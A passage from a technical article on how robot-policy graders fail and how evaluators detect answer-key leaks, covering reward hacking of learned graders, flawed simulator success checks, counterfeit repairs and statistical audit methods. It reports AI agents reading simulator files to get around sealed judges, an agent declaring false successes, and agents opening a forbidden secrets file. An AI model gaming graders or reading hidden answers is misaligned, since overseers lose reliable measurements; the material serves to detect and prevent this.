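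Suppose the mug robot makes 100 attempts early in training. It puts the mug away properly in 20 of them. In another 10 it knocks the mug out of view and closes an empty drawer, and the grader accepts those too. The grader rejects the other 70. If the developers then train the policy to copy the accepted attempts, and it copies them perfectly, the results change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
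| Mug in a closed drawer | 20% | 67% |
| Empty drawer closed | 10% | 33% |
| Other failures | 70% | 0% |
| Reported success rate | 30% | 100% |
| False-acceptance rate | 12.5% | 100% |

The robot now puts the mug away more than three times as often. But the grader now accepts every remaining failure, even though neither the grader nor the key has changed and the policy has had access to neither.

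A policy can exploit a grader's blind spot without anyone intending it to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case from outside robotics in which an automatic optimiser raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording that a language-model judge rewarded. Nothing in the record of its revisions had pointed it towards that weakness, but copying the wording was an easier way to raise the score than being more precise.

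### Flawed checks in simulators

Even short success checks that read a simulator's exact state give wrong results in some situations, partly because benchmark makers often test them only on demonstrations. RoboTwin 2.0, for example, keeps a test scene only if a scripted expert passes the check there, which shows that the check accepts one way of doing the task. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, searched for errors in situations that experts never reach.

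In this procedure, a language model reads the instruction and writes down what must be true once the task is done. It then reads the check's code and writes down what the check accepts. Where the two differ, it proposes up to four situations in which it predicts the check will be wrong, and writes short programs to produce them in the unmodified simulator. If the check returns the predicted result, another model looks at pictures of the scene, without seeing the code, and decides whether the robot did the task.

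Across 142 tasks, the model proposed 568 situations, and the check gave the predicted verdict in 183. The visual review rejected about two thirds of these, often because the robot could not have produced the situation. After duplicates were removed, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained. Two people confirmed all 61 and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases.

| Benchmark | Defects that accept a failure | Defects that reject a success | Example |
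|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | "Shake bottle" accepts a bottle that the robot lifts but never shakes |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | A digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same |

Many of the RoboTwin defects arise because the check uses the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. In one case, the robot was holding a computer mouse 21 cm above its stand when the program sent the command to open. The check immediately reported success and the episode ended, with the mouse still in the gripper. Song and colleagues continued ten such episodes, and the object ended up in the right place every time. For a policy that would release the object, the credit is only slightly early, but the check would also credit a policy that stopped there without finishing the task,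 and the recorded episodes would look identical.

The researchers then repaired the checks and re-scored rollouts from published policies. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, the scores of five policies fell by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. On the 11 RoboDojo tasks with defects, the scores of six policies rose by 0.9 to 9.1 points. The policy rankings did not change on any of the three benchmarks.

Individual tasks changed much more. In "click bell", the original check accepts any contact the simulator reports, even across a gap of up to 2 cm. After the repair, X-VLA's success rate on this task fell from 95% to 20%, while the policy LingBot-VA kept all its successes. Song and colleagues do not investigate why X-VLA stops above the bell, so this may be an ordinary grader error rather than a result of selecting for high scores. Still, a developer choosing between saved versions of X-VLA by their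 original scores on this task would have had no reason to prefer one that touched the bell.

In *Faster and Better?* (September 2026), Chen, Zhou and colleagues studied methods that speed up a policy by approximating its calculations. These methods add no new ability, so the researchers were suspicious when a faster version outscored the original policy. They plotted the paths of objects against the region that the check accepts, and extended the audit to seven benchmarks. They found 22 bugs and four design limitations, such as unrealistic object weights and checks that ignore how an object reached its target.

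The table shows the effect of four corrections on the original policy and on the fastest of three accelerated versions:

| Task | Flaw | Original policy | Accelerated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe on a mat | The check requires the toe to point as it does in the demonstrations | 65% → 74% | 68% → 69% |
| Put bottles in a bin | A bottle that the robot knocks off the table can count | 24% → 24% | 26% → 22% |
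| Place a fan | The fan weighs 10 grams instead of 600 | 40% → 38% | 61% → 33% |
| LIBERO-PRO Spatial-Task | The robot gets instructions from outdated file names | 0.4% → 53.2% | 0.4% → 52.8% |

On the shoe, bottle and fan tasks, a developer would have picked the accelerated version based on the original scores but the original policy based on the corrected ones. The bottle gap is only two points under either set of scores and may be due to chance. Flaws can also hide success, as the last row shows. In one LIBERO-PRO task, the instruction told the robot to turn a stove on, but the check required the stove to be off. In RoboCasa, by contrast, one task could already count as complete when the episode began. When Chen and colleagues excluded the scenes where this happened, a policy's score on the task fell from 20% to 0%.

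### Learned graders under training

Song's and Chen's audits locate blind spots but do not show that training drives a policy into one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticHack* by training a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Depending on the run, the reward came from Robometer, a published model that scores robot videos against an instruction, from a second model, RoboReward-8B, or from the simulator's own measure of whether the arm had opened the right drawer. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

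| Source of the reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The results were similar on a physical arm. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's signal.

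A developer would probably have noticed nothing wrong, because the success rate rose and the grader looked accurate. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure stayed high because most failures were attempts that made no progress, and Robometer scored those low.

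Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about this kind of training, which rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let π₀(τ) be the probability of rollout τ under the starting policy, r(τ) its score, and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained policy is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of the rollouts it is compared with. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all rollouts 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, while attempts that made no progress became less common.

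With a weak penalty, the highest scores matter most. In one variant, the researchers froze the policy's network and let training choose only which of 24 fixed patterns of random noise to feed into it. In two runs, training settled on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell.

The explanation uses only rollouts from before training, so the researchers could test it by predicting the results of training. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the second position. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make stacking the decoy more common only if the decoy stood there. Decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69% of rollouts in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in two others. The predictions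 had the right direction in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. Successful advance predictions are much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, though the studies cover only two tasks.

### When the remaining failures are harder to see

A policy's failures can also become harder for a grader to detect when the grader's verdicts aren't used in training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a scripted controller that places a cube in a tray. In each round it tried 100 combinations of settings, such as release height, and moved towards those that had succeeded according to the simulator. The researchers also recorded a VLM's verdict on every attempt but didn't use it to choose settings. They were interested in "hovers", failures in which the gripper holds the cube over the tray and never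 lets go.

| | Without learning | While learning from true successes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the VLM accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

As the controller learned, failures that the VLM accepted became rarer overall, but they made up a larger share of the remaining failures. The camera was low and in front of the tray, so when the gripper held the cube below the rim, the rim could hide the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the VLM accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Over the same period of learning, the share of hovers below the rim rose from 31% to 53%.

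Some of this may be specific to the controller, which used the same height settings whether it released the cube or held on. Learning to release lower therefore also lowered the remaining hovers. A control condition that updated the settings using every attempt, good or bad, raised the VLM's acceptance of hovers to 41.4%. A neural network might not show the same effect.

In other experiments, Guan and colleagues used the VLM's verdicts to select the attempts a policy learned from. For comparison, they shuffled the verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. Each batch kept the same number of wrong verdicts, but the accepted failures were now random rather than the ones that had fooled the VLM. In one setting, a low camera made it hard to see that a cube was behind the tray, not in it. With the real verdicts, 15.4% of the final attempts left the cube there and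 75.8% succeeded. With the shuffled verdicts, the figures were 1.2% and 92.8%. A blind spot can therefore do far more harm than the same number of random errors. The effect was clear in four of eight settings, so it depends heavily on the grader, task and camera.

An approximate grader can lead to worse policies even without a dramatic failure. In *JET* (2026), a search for programs that push a block onto a target reached an average coverage of 77% when the grader calculated the overlap exactly, and 62% when it used a fixed rubric.

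### An agent that wrote its own success check

In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents practised in simulated scenes without instructions or an official judge, so each agent had to write its own success check. Claude Opus 5 built the detector already mentioned, and 91% of the successes it declared were false. The episodes used to tune it included only three failures, and the object never moved in any of them, so the detector could separate them from the successes just by checking for movement.

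The agent also used the check to decide when to stop, and 637 rollouts ended without another grasp attempt. The agent saved the wrong conclusion in its notes as a fact, and later sessions inherited it. The run scored 4.6% overall, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup. Runs in this study varied a lot, so the bad check may not account for the whole gap.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) suggests why false successes during a task are so harmful. The researchers added errors to a detector that signaled to a planning model when the robot had finished each command. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false successes badly reduced performance, probably because the planner moved on too early. False failures did less damage because the next check usually corrected them.

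On physical robots, SEAR's agents had an outside evaluator but chose their own practice conditions by resetting the scene themselves. Practice ended after ten successes in a row. Of the six runs that reached this point, only one succeeded in all ten scenes set up by an operator, and two succeeded in only four. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. Only 10 of one agent's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. Because the agent had practised mostly on easy cases, its practice results were misleading even when the evaluator's verdicts were correct.

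### Selection or intent

OpenAI wrote that its method could produce policies that "trick the evaluators", but the training process is enough to explain the simulated hand's behavior without assuming an intention to deceive. The same is true of Luo and colleagues' drawer policies, which generate arm movements and had no description of the grader. Guan and colleagues' controller is a script with a few adjustable numbers, and in their main experiment it did not receive the VLM's verdicts.

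SEAR's self-built detector is a less clear case, because a language model can reason about how graders work. But the error was most likely an honest mistake, since there was no official judge to fool during practice and the error spoiled the agent's own work. Other agents in the same study got around the sealed judge, for example by reading object shapes from simulator files. Tsui and colleagues likewise disqualified a program for reading simulator state. These agents wrote code to get information they were not supposed to have, which is better evidence of intent than a high score from a failed rollout. An evaluator can block access to those files, but that does not prevent selection for policies that pass the grader without doing the task.

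### Remedies that researchers have measured

Extra evidence can help if it reveals the failure that the grader misses. In the setting where cubes ended up behind the tray, Guan and colleagues had the VLM check each accepted attempt again from a second camera. This required another image and another query, and the final success rate rose from 75.6% to 94.0%. Making the grader stricter was less reliable. It raised the success rate by about 11 points in three settings but lowered it from 91.4% to 72.8% in another. In an earlier test, the stricter threshold in that setting had kept only about a third of the true successes, so the controller probably had too few good examples to learn from.

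After each simulated rollout, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction did not mention back in its starting position, rendered the images again and gave those to the grader, Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no credit, because the new images showed that drawer in its starting position. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. On the physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training. The method needs no human labels, but it requires a simulator that can move the objects back. Training the policy more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

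Song and colleagues repaired checks that read simulator state by measuring physical contact instead of gripper commands, making the conditions match the instruction, and requiring success to last for one second. The repaired checks still accepted 1,233 expert episodes, so the repairs had not made the tasks too hard for the experts. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that, on a physical robot, an agent's revision of its own check cut false successes by two thirds on 103 attempts that the agent had not used for the revision. But refining a grader's prompt is not always enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of adjustments against expert labels that failed to fix the judge.

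Developers can also check for this problem before training. Luo and colleagues recommend collecting one batch of rollouts from the starting policy, labelling each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and comparing the average scores of the three groups. This takes between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, so a person could label them by hand.

Such a test finds only the kinds of failure that its examples include. Before their main experiment, Guan and colleagues tested the same VLM on staged failures with the same tray and low camera. The VLM accepted none of these failures, and the researchers recorded that setting as having no blind spot, but all the hovers in the set were above the rim.

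## Tests that reveal a leak

An evaluator can look for a leak by changing one part of an evaluation and checking whether the results respond as they should. If the grader uses only the key and the recording, a different key should change its verdicts and different demonstrations should not. If the policy has no access to the key, changing the key should make no difference to how the robot moves. Seven such tests cover most of the routes described so far:

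| Test | What the evaluator changes | Result without a leak | Result with a leak | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped key | An arbitrary requirement in the key | The robot meets the new requirement only by chance | The robot meets it more often than chance | Developers who learned an earlier version |
| No evidence | The grader gets a blank recording, or the robot stays still | No passes | Some passes | Reference material that matters only when the view is unclear |
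| Reversed or mismatched video | The recording | The verdict fits the new recording | The verdict fits the expected outcome | Failures whose last frame looks right |
| New demonstrations | The demonstrations, but not the key | Verdicts change no more often than on a simple repeat | Verdicts change more often | Habits that both sets share |
| Rewritten criteria | The key, after the rollouts | The policy keeps its lead over rivals | The lead shrinks or disappears | Leaked object positions |
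| Fresh scenes | The starting scenes | The score moves about as much as a comparison policy's | The score falls further | Knowledge of the key |
| Planted marker | A meaningless string in the reference files | The string appears nowhere else | The string turns up in a prompt, program or log | Information that someone copies without the string |

### Swapping the key

To test a policy, the evaluator adds a requirement that the instruction does not mention and that has two versions, either of which the robot could meet. In the mug task, this could be the direction of the handle. Before each of 40 rollouts, the evaluator tosses a coin to decide whether the key will require the handle to point left or right. These rollouts do not count towards the published score.

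A policy that cannot read the key will match the coin in about 20 of the 40 rollouts. This is true even if the robot always leaves the handle on the left, because the coin is random. Suppose it matches 29 times. The probability of at least 29 matches by luck is

P(X ≥ 29) = [C(40, 29) + C(40, 30) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.003,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts out of 40. Luck is a poor explanation, so the evaluator should look for the route by which the policy learned the requirement. If the policy follows the key in a share a of rollouts and ignores it in the rest, it will match in a + (1 − a)/2 of them. Setting this equal to 29/40 gives a = 45%, although with so few rollouts anything from about 15% to 70% is plausible.

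An occasional leak is much harder to detect. A policy that follows the key in 10% of rollouts will match the coin 55% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 600 rollouts for an 80% chance of detecting the leak. Running that many is practical in a simulator but rarely on a physical robot.

The evaluator also cannot use the coin flip to catch developers who read the key months ago, because their program will contain the old tolerance even if the file has changed. The evaluator can instead re-score their existing rollouts under rewritten criteria. When Huang and colleagues did this, the lead from reading the criteria disappeared.

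To test a grader, the evaluator keeps the recordings and changes the instruction and key together. If both now name the middle drawer, the grader should fail every recording in which the mug ends up in the top drawer. Passes suggest that it is relying on something other than the instruction and key. The false key should be as believable as the true one, because prior knowledge of the right answer often led Lee and colleagues' models to override a false reference.

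### Removing or replacing the evidence

A system can give a correct answer without looking at the evidence. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested models that extract figures from the datasheets of electronic components. A formatting setting had disabled one model's tools, so it never opened a datasheet, yet it passed the accuracy check on every item. The researchers noticed this only when one of them read the log of tool calls.

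In 100 later attempts, the tools returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The two models answered in only 8 of these, and none of the answers was right. Six came from the wrong datasheet and two from memory.

To test for a leak, an evaluator can replace the rollout video with a blank one or with a recording of a different rollout. If the grader passes the blank video, the wording of the instruction may be the cause, so the evaluator should run the test with and without the suspect material, such as a demonstration frame. If the grader passes the video only when the frame is included, the frame is responsible.

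A grading program that reads simulator state can be tested with a robot that never moves. Chen and colleagues found a RoboCasa task that could count as complete when the episode began, which this test would have exposed. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must take measurements with instruments, includes a similar baseline for guessing. The best single answer an agent could give without an experiment falls within the tolerance in 4% of cases on average.

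An evaluator can create failure cases without recording anything new by reversing videos of successful rollouts. In a reversed mug rollout, the mug starts in the drawer and ends on the table, so the grader should fail it. These failures are easy to detect because the mug is in plain view at the end. The evaluator should therefore add mismatched cases, such as the log of a successful rollout paired with a video that ends with the drawer closed and empty.

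### New demonstrations and fresh scenes

Replacing the demonstrations with a second set that leads to the same key should not change the verdicts. To test this, the evaluator uses the new set to rebuild everything the grader receives, then grades the same recordings again. The evaluator also regrades them with the original material as a baseline. If this repeat changes 6 of 200 verdicts and the new demonstrations change 20, the other 14 need an explanation. The two sets should differ in as many ways as possible, including the hand, the drawer and the camera position, because the test cannot detect the influence of anything they have in common.

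A test on new scenes also needs a baseline, because the new scenes may just be harder. Suppose the policy under test falls from 80% to 60% on new scenes, while a policy whose developers never had the old scenes falls from 70% to 66%. Greater difficulty probably accounts for about 4 points of the drop, leaving 16 that may come from fitting the old scenes. That fit could come from a leak or from permitted training. The new scenes should also differ from what the original generator produces, as Jiang and colleagues' CALVIN scenes did.

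### Planting a marker

The evaluator can put an invented string, such as a fake cabinet serial number, in the answer key and the demonstration files. The string has no legitimate way to reach the policy's workspace or the grader's prompt, so even one appearance in either place shows a leak. If each recipient's copy contains a different string, the evaluator can also tell whose copy leaked.

Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, uses markers of this kind in software tasks for training AI agents, so that developers can recognise and remove copies that end up in training data. Ghosh also searches for the expected answers in every software image the agent can reach. This search finds answers copied without the marker, but not paraphrases.

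A log of which files the agent opens catches more, but the evaluator has to interpret it carefully. In one of Ghosh's tasks, the agent had to replace a leaked access key without opening a file of other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened the file in 11 of 24 episodes, usually by searching the whole project for the old key. The search was often a last check that no copy remained, and some filtered the forbidden file out of the results. In another 24 episodes, the instruction said that such a search counts as opening the file, and none of the agents opened it. A robot agent could open an answer-key file through a similar search, so the evaluator has to check whether anything from the file affected the program.

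### Checking the test with a deliberate leak

A test that finds no leak is reassuring only if it would have detected one had it existed. One way to check is to create a leak of known size, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did with a simulated arm in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*. The arm receives an early cue that specifies how to grasp an object and which of two slots to put it in. It then has to wait, grasp the object, wait again and place it. The policy's only memory between steps is a small code whose contents the researchers can measure. During the second wait, the policy needs one bit to remember which slot to use.

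During that second wait, the researchers added a side channel by shifting the reported height of the object in the gripper slightly up or down, depending on the correct slot. This shift was on top of 2 mm of ordinary sensor noise. For each shift size, they trained 16 policies and tested them with the leak still present.

| Shift in reported height | None | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
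| Average success rate | 59% | 52% | 61% | 83% | 84% | 96% |
| Policies that reliably chose the right slot | 5 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Of these, memory held less than 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Of these, memory did not hold the slot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, memory failed a check of slot and grasp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 13 |

Success rose from 59% to 96%, and the policies copied the expert's movements more accurately. Someone looking only at performance would have concluded that the policies had improved.

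The detector chosen in advance flagged policies that picked the right slot with too little in memory. It caught 1 of the 96 policies, because the others had filled their memory with unrelated information. After seeing this, the researchers checked whether the memory held the slot. That worked better at 2 mm but worse at 8 mm, where policies could copy the leaked signal into memory. The broader check caught 13 of 16 at 8 mm.

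On separate recordings with no injected leak, the broader check raised false alarms for 51 of 627 policies that chose correctly (8.1%), and the narrower check raised them for 18 (2.9%). Both checks were devised after the results were known, so they need a test on new data. Even at these rates, an alarm is a reason to investigate. Most evaluators could not use either check, because they cannot read a policy's memory so easily.

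A simpler method is to train a classifier to predict the secret from the policy's inputs. In clean recordings of this task, a classifier guessed the slot correctly 46% of the time during the second wait, close to the 50% expected by chance. Such probes and the memory checks had already uncovered three flaws in the researchers' own benchmarks, including a camera frame that the software saved one step late. For the mug task, the evaluator could train a classifier to predict the mug's starting position from all the policy's inputs except the camera images. If the classifier does better than chance, those other inputs are revealing the position.

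Detectors can also report leaks that do not exist. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models had memorised published software fixes. Their scorer searched each model's answer for lines from the real fix. To measure false alarms, they also compared each answer with fixes for other problems, where a match could not mean memorisation. Two of them then reviewed a sample by hand. Both matches reported for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were false, and the reviewers could not establish that the scorer caught enough real cases. The team had decided beforehand not to draw conclusions from a scorer that failed this validation, so they left open whether the models had memorised the fixes.

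### Checks before a benchmark opens

Many faults take less effort to find before anyone competes. Wang and colleagues admit a task to *Embodied First Exam* only if an idle robot fails it and the reference solution, if one exists, passes. A full reference solution exists for 686 tasks and a partial one for 78. The other 392 rely on the original success rule and a human review. Before adding a set of tasks, they also tell an agent to pass the tasks without solving them. If the agent passes even one this way, they don't add the set until they have repaired the grader.

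Telling an agent to cheat is the most informative of these checks. An idle robot and a perfect solution test only the extremes, and Song and colleagues found 61 defects mostly by examining cases between them. A cheating agent searches those cases, but it finds only the defects that one model can discover in the time it has.

Using known wrong answers makes the check repeatable. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, tested its grader on repairs already known to be correct or wrong. The grader accepted the correct repair in all 592 checks and rejected all 1,480 wrong ones. But every wrong repair left the original fault in place, so these results do not show whether the grader would reject a repair that fixes the fault but breaks something else.

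Ghosh avoids this weakness by having most of the scripted cheats complete the whole task honestly and add one violation. A grader passes only if it gives full marks to every honest solution and zero to every cheat. The released tasks come with 40 cheats and four honest solutions, two per task. The two solutions for each task use different methods, so a grader that recognises only one method will fail.

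New cheats kept turning up after the first list. One script stored a secret backwards in a file and reversed it at runtime, and the grader gave it full marks until Ghosh added a check. Later, Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that the graders rewarded in 127 episodes on eight tasks, only one of which has been released. Ghosh warns that a policy trained against the graders might still find holes that ordinary use does not.

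For the mug task, the honest attempts could include a left-handed robot using the middle drawer and a robot that lifts the mug before opening anything. The cheats could include closing an empty drawer, leaving the handle jammed in the frame, and holding the drawer shut with one hand.

*HandsOn* (2026), a simulation benchmark for dexterous robots, requires a card for each task before data collection begins. The card lists the known shortcuts and the physical evidence of success, separately from the program's own success signal. Human operators then run at least 20 trial episodes, and the labels must show 98% agreement with that evidence. If the program later reports a success that the evidence does not support, the team suspends the task until it has repaired and retested the check.

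### When every counterfeit passes

*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) shows how badly a reasonable grader can do on this kind of test. The benchmark contains 33 real faults in robot navigation software. An AI model proposes a repair, and the grader runs the repaired robot in simulation and checks measurements such as its distance from the goal and its speed. For 11 of the faults, Tuzikov wrote a counterfeit repair that hides the failure without fixing it, and the grader accepted all 11. It also accepted five correct repairs, so a test with only correct repairs would not have revealed the problem.

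In one case, setting a parameter to zero made the program divide by zero. The real repair raises the value to a safe minimum. The counterfeit repair accepts the new value and reports success, but stores the value where no other part of the program reads it. The robot moves the same way with either repair.

Tuzikov then re-scored the same runs with a stricter rule. The original rule required each run to fall within a range based on the correct repair. The new one required the runs as a group to have the same distribution of measurements as runs with the correct repair.

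| Rule | Counterfeits rejected, out of 11 | Correct repairs rejected, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original range for each run | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison of distributions, 1% significance level | 4 | 0 |
| Comparison of distributions, 5% significance level | 7 | 1 |

The 1% version improves results on this small sample without making anything worse. But no rule can detect counterfeit repairs that leave every recorded measurement the same as a real repair would. Catching them would require recording something new, such as the parameter value the program used. The same limit applies to a mug test whose only camera cannot see into the drawer. If an empty drawer and a full one look identical on camera, the evaluator needs another camera, because changing the grader's prompt will not help.

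### Auditing the verdicts afterwards

After the rollouts finish, the evaluator can have people judge a random sample of the accepted ones, using the recording and the key. The reviewers should not know the grader's verdict or which policy they are watching. When the Toyota team rechecked rollouts for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, it found a 2.31% discrepancy on success, or about 17 of roughly 730 rollouts. That rate covers rejected rollouts as well as accepted ones, so it is not the share of accepted rollouts that failed.

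A smaller sample can be enough to bound that share. Suppose the evaluator wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the accepted rollouts failed. If the true share were 5%, a random sample of n would contain no failures with probability 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5% when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

so 59 rollouts are enough if the reviewers find no failures at all. Allowing for a few failures takes a larger sample:

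| Failures allowed in the sample | Accepted rollouts to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

The evaluator must choose the row in advance, because extending the sample after a failure would weaken the guarantee. A larger sample is worth the extra rollouts. Even if only 1% of accepted rollouts failed, the smallest sample, 59, would have a 45% chance of containing at least one failure and missing the target. With 153 rollouts and three failures allowed, the chance of missing it falls to about 7%.

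These numbers assume independent rollouts. Ye and Lin's detector raised no false alarms in 207 runs, which would put the false-alarm rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent. But the runs repeated the same 25 items with three models. Treating each combination of item and model as one observation raises the bound to 4.0%, and treating each item as one raises it to about 11%. A mug audit of 59 rollouts from ten starting scenes has the same problem, so the sample should cover as many scenes as possible.

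To correct a success rate, the evaluator also has to sample rejected rollouts. Neither sample will reveal a leaked mug position, because the verdicts are still correct when the position leaks.

If any of these tests reveals a leak, closing it and rerunning everything may not be enough. In a late code review, Ye and Lin discovered two ways their prompt had given the agent the expected answer. They closed both and repeated all the runs, but they had chosen the test items and some of the pass thresholds while the leak was open. A threshold chosen because leaky runs passed it is still too generous after the leak is closed. An evaluator in that position should have someone who has not seen the old results set the thresholds again.

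### What to report

In their survey of coding agents for robots, Li and colleagues list five facts that papers rarely state: the cost of an evaluation, how much results vary, whether the agent could see the judge, how often the judge is wrong, and how well simulated results match real ones. The third and fourth determine whether a reader can rule out a leak.

Visibility includes indirect feedback. In most sets of tasks in *Embodied First Exam*, the episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so the agent can tell that it has passed. In RoboDojo's standard setting, Wang and colleagues let episodes continue after a success, so that an agent cannot keep trying until the episode stops. A report should state whether episodes end on success and include any scores, error messages or recordings the developers received.

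A leak test should also separate the routes the evaluator has ruled out from those nobody has checked. Yang and colleagues examined nine setups on a public leaderboard for AI agents. For each setup, they asked whether answers could have reached the system by three routes: its training data, a search during the test, or the evaluation software. They called a route closed only if they had complete evidence, and marked it unknown if they had none. They could not call any of the 27 routes closed, and they confirmed leaks in four of the nine setups, all through the evaluation software.

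For the mug test, a report along these lines might read:

| Fact | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who saw the key, and when | Its author, from 2 March; an outside auditor, from 9 March; no developer before the test ended on 30 April |
| What the grader received | Version 2 of the key and the recording; no demonstrations, logs or policy names |
| What feedback went back | Individual verdicts on 200 practice rollouts; one total score from the test |
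| The grader's errors on policy A | Accepted 4 of 80 failures and 76 of 80 successes in a random, hand-labelled sample |
| The grader's errors on policy B | Accepted 19 of 80 failures and 75 of 80 successes in a random, hand-labelled sample |
| Leak tests | Swapped key: 21 matches in 40; no planted marker found outside the reference files |
| Not known | Whether either policy's base model had trained on public videos of the same cabinet |
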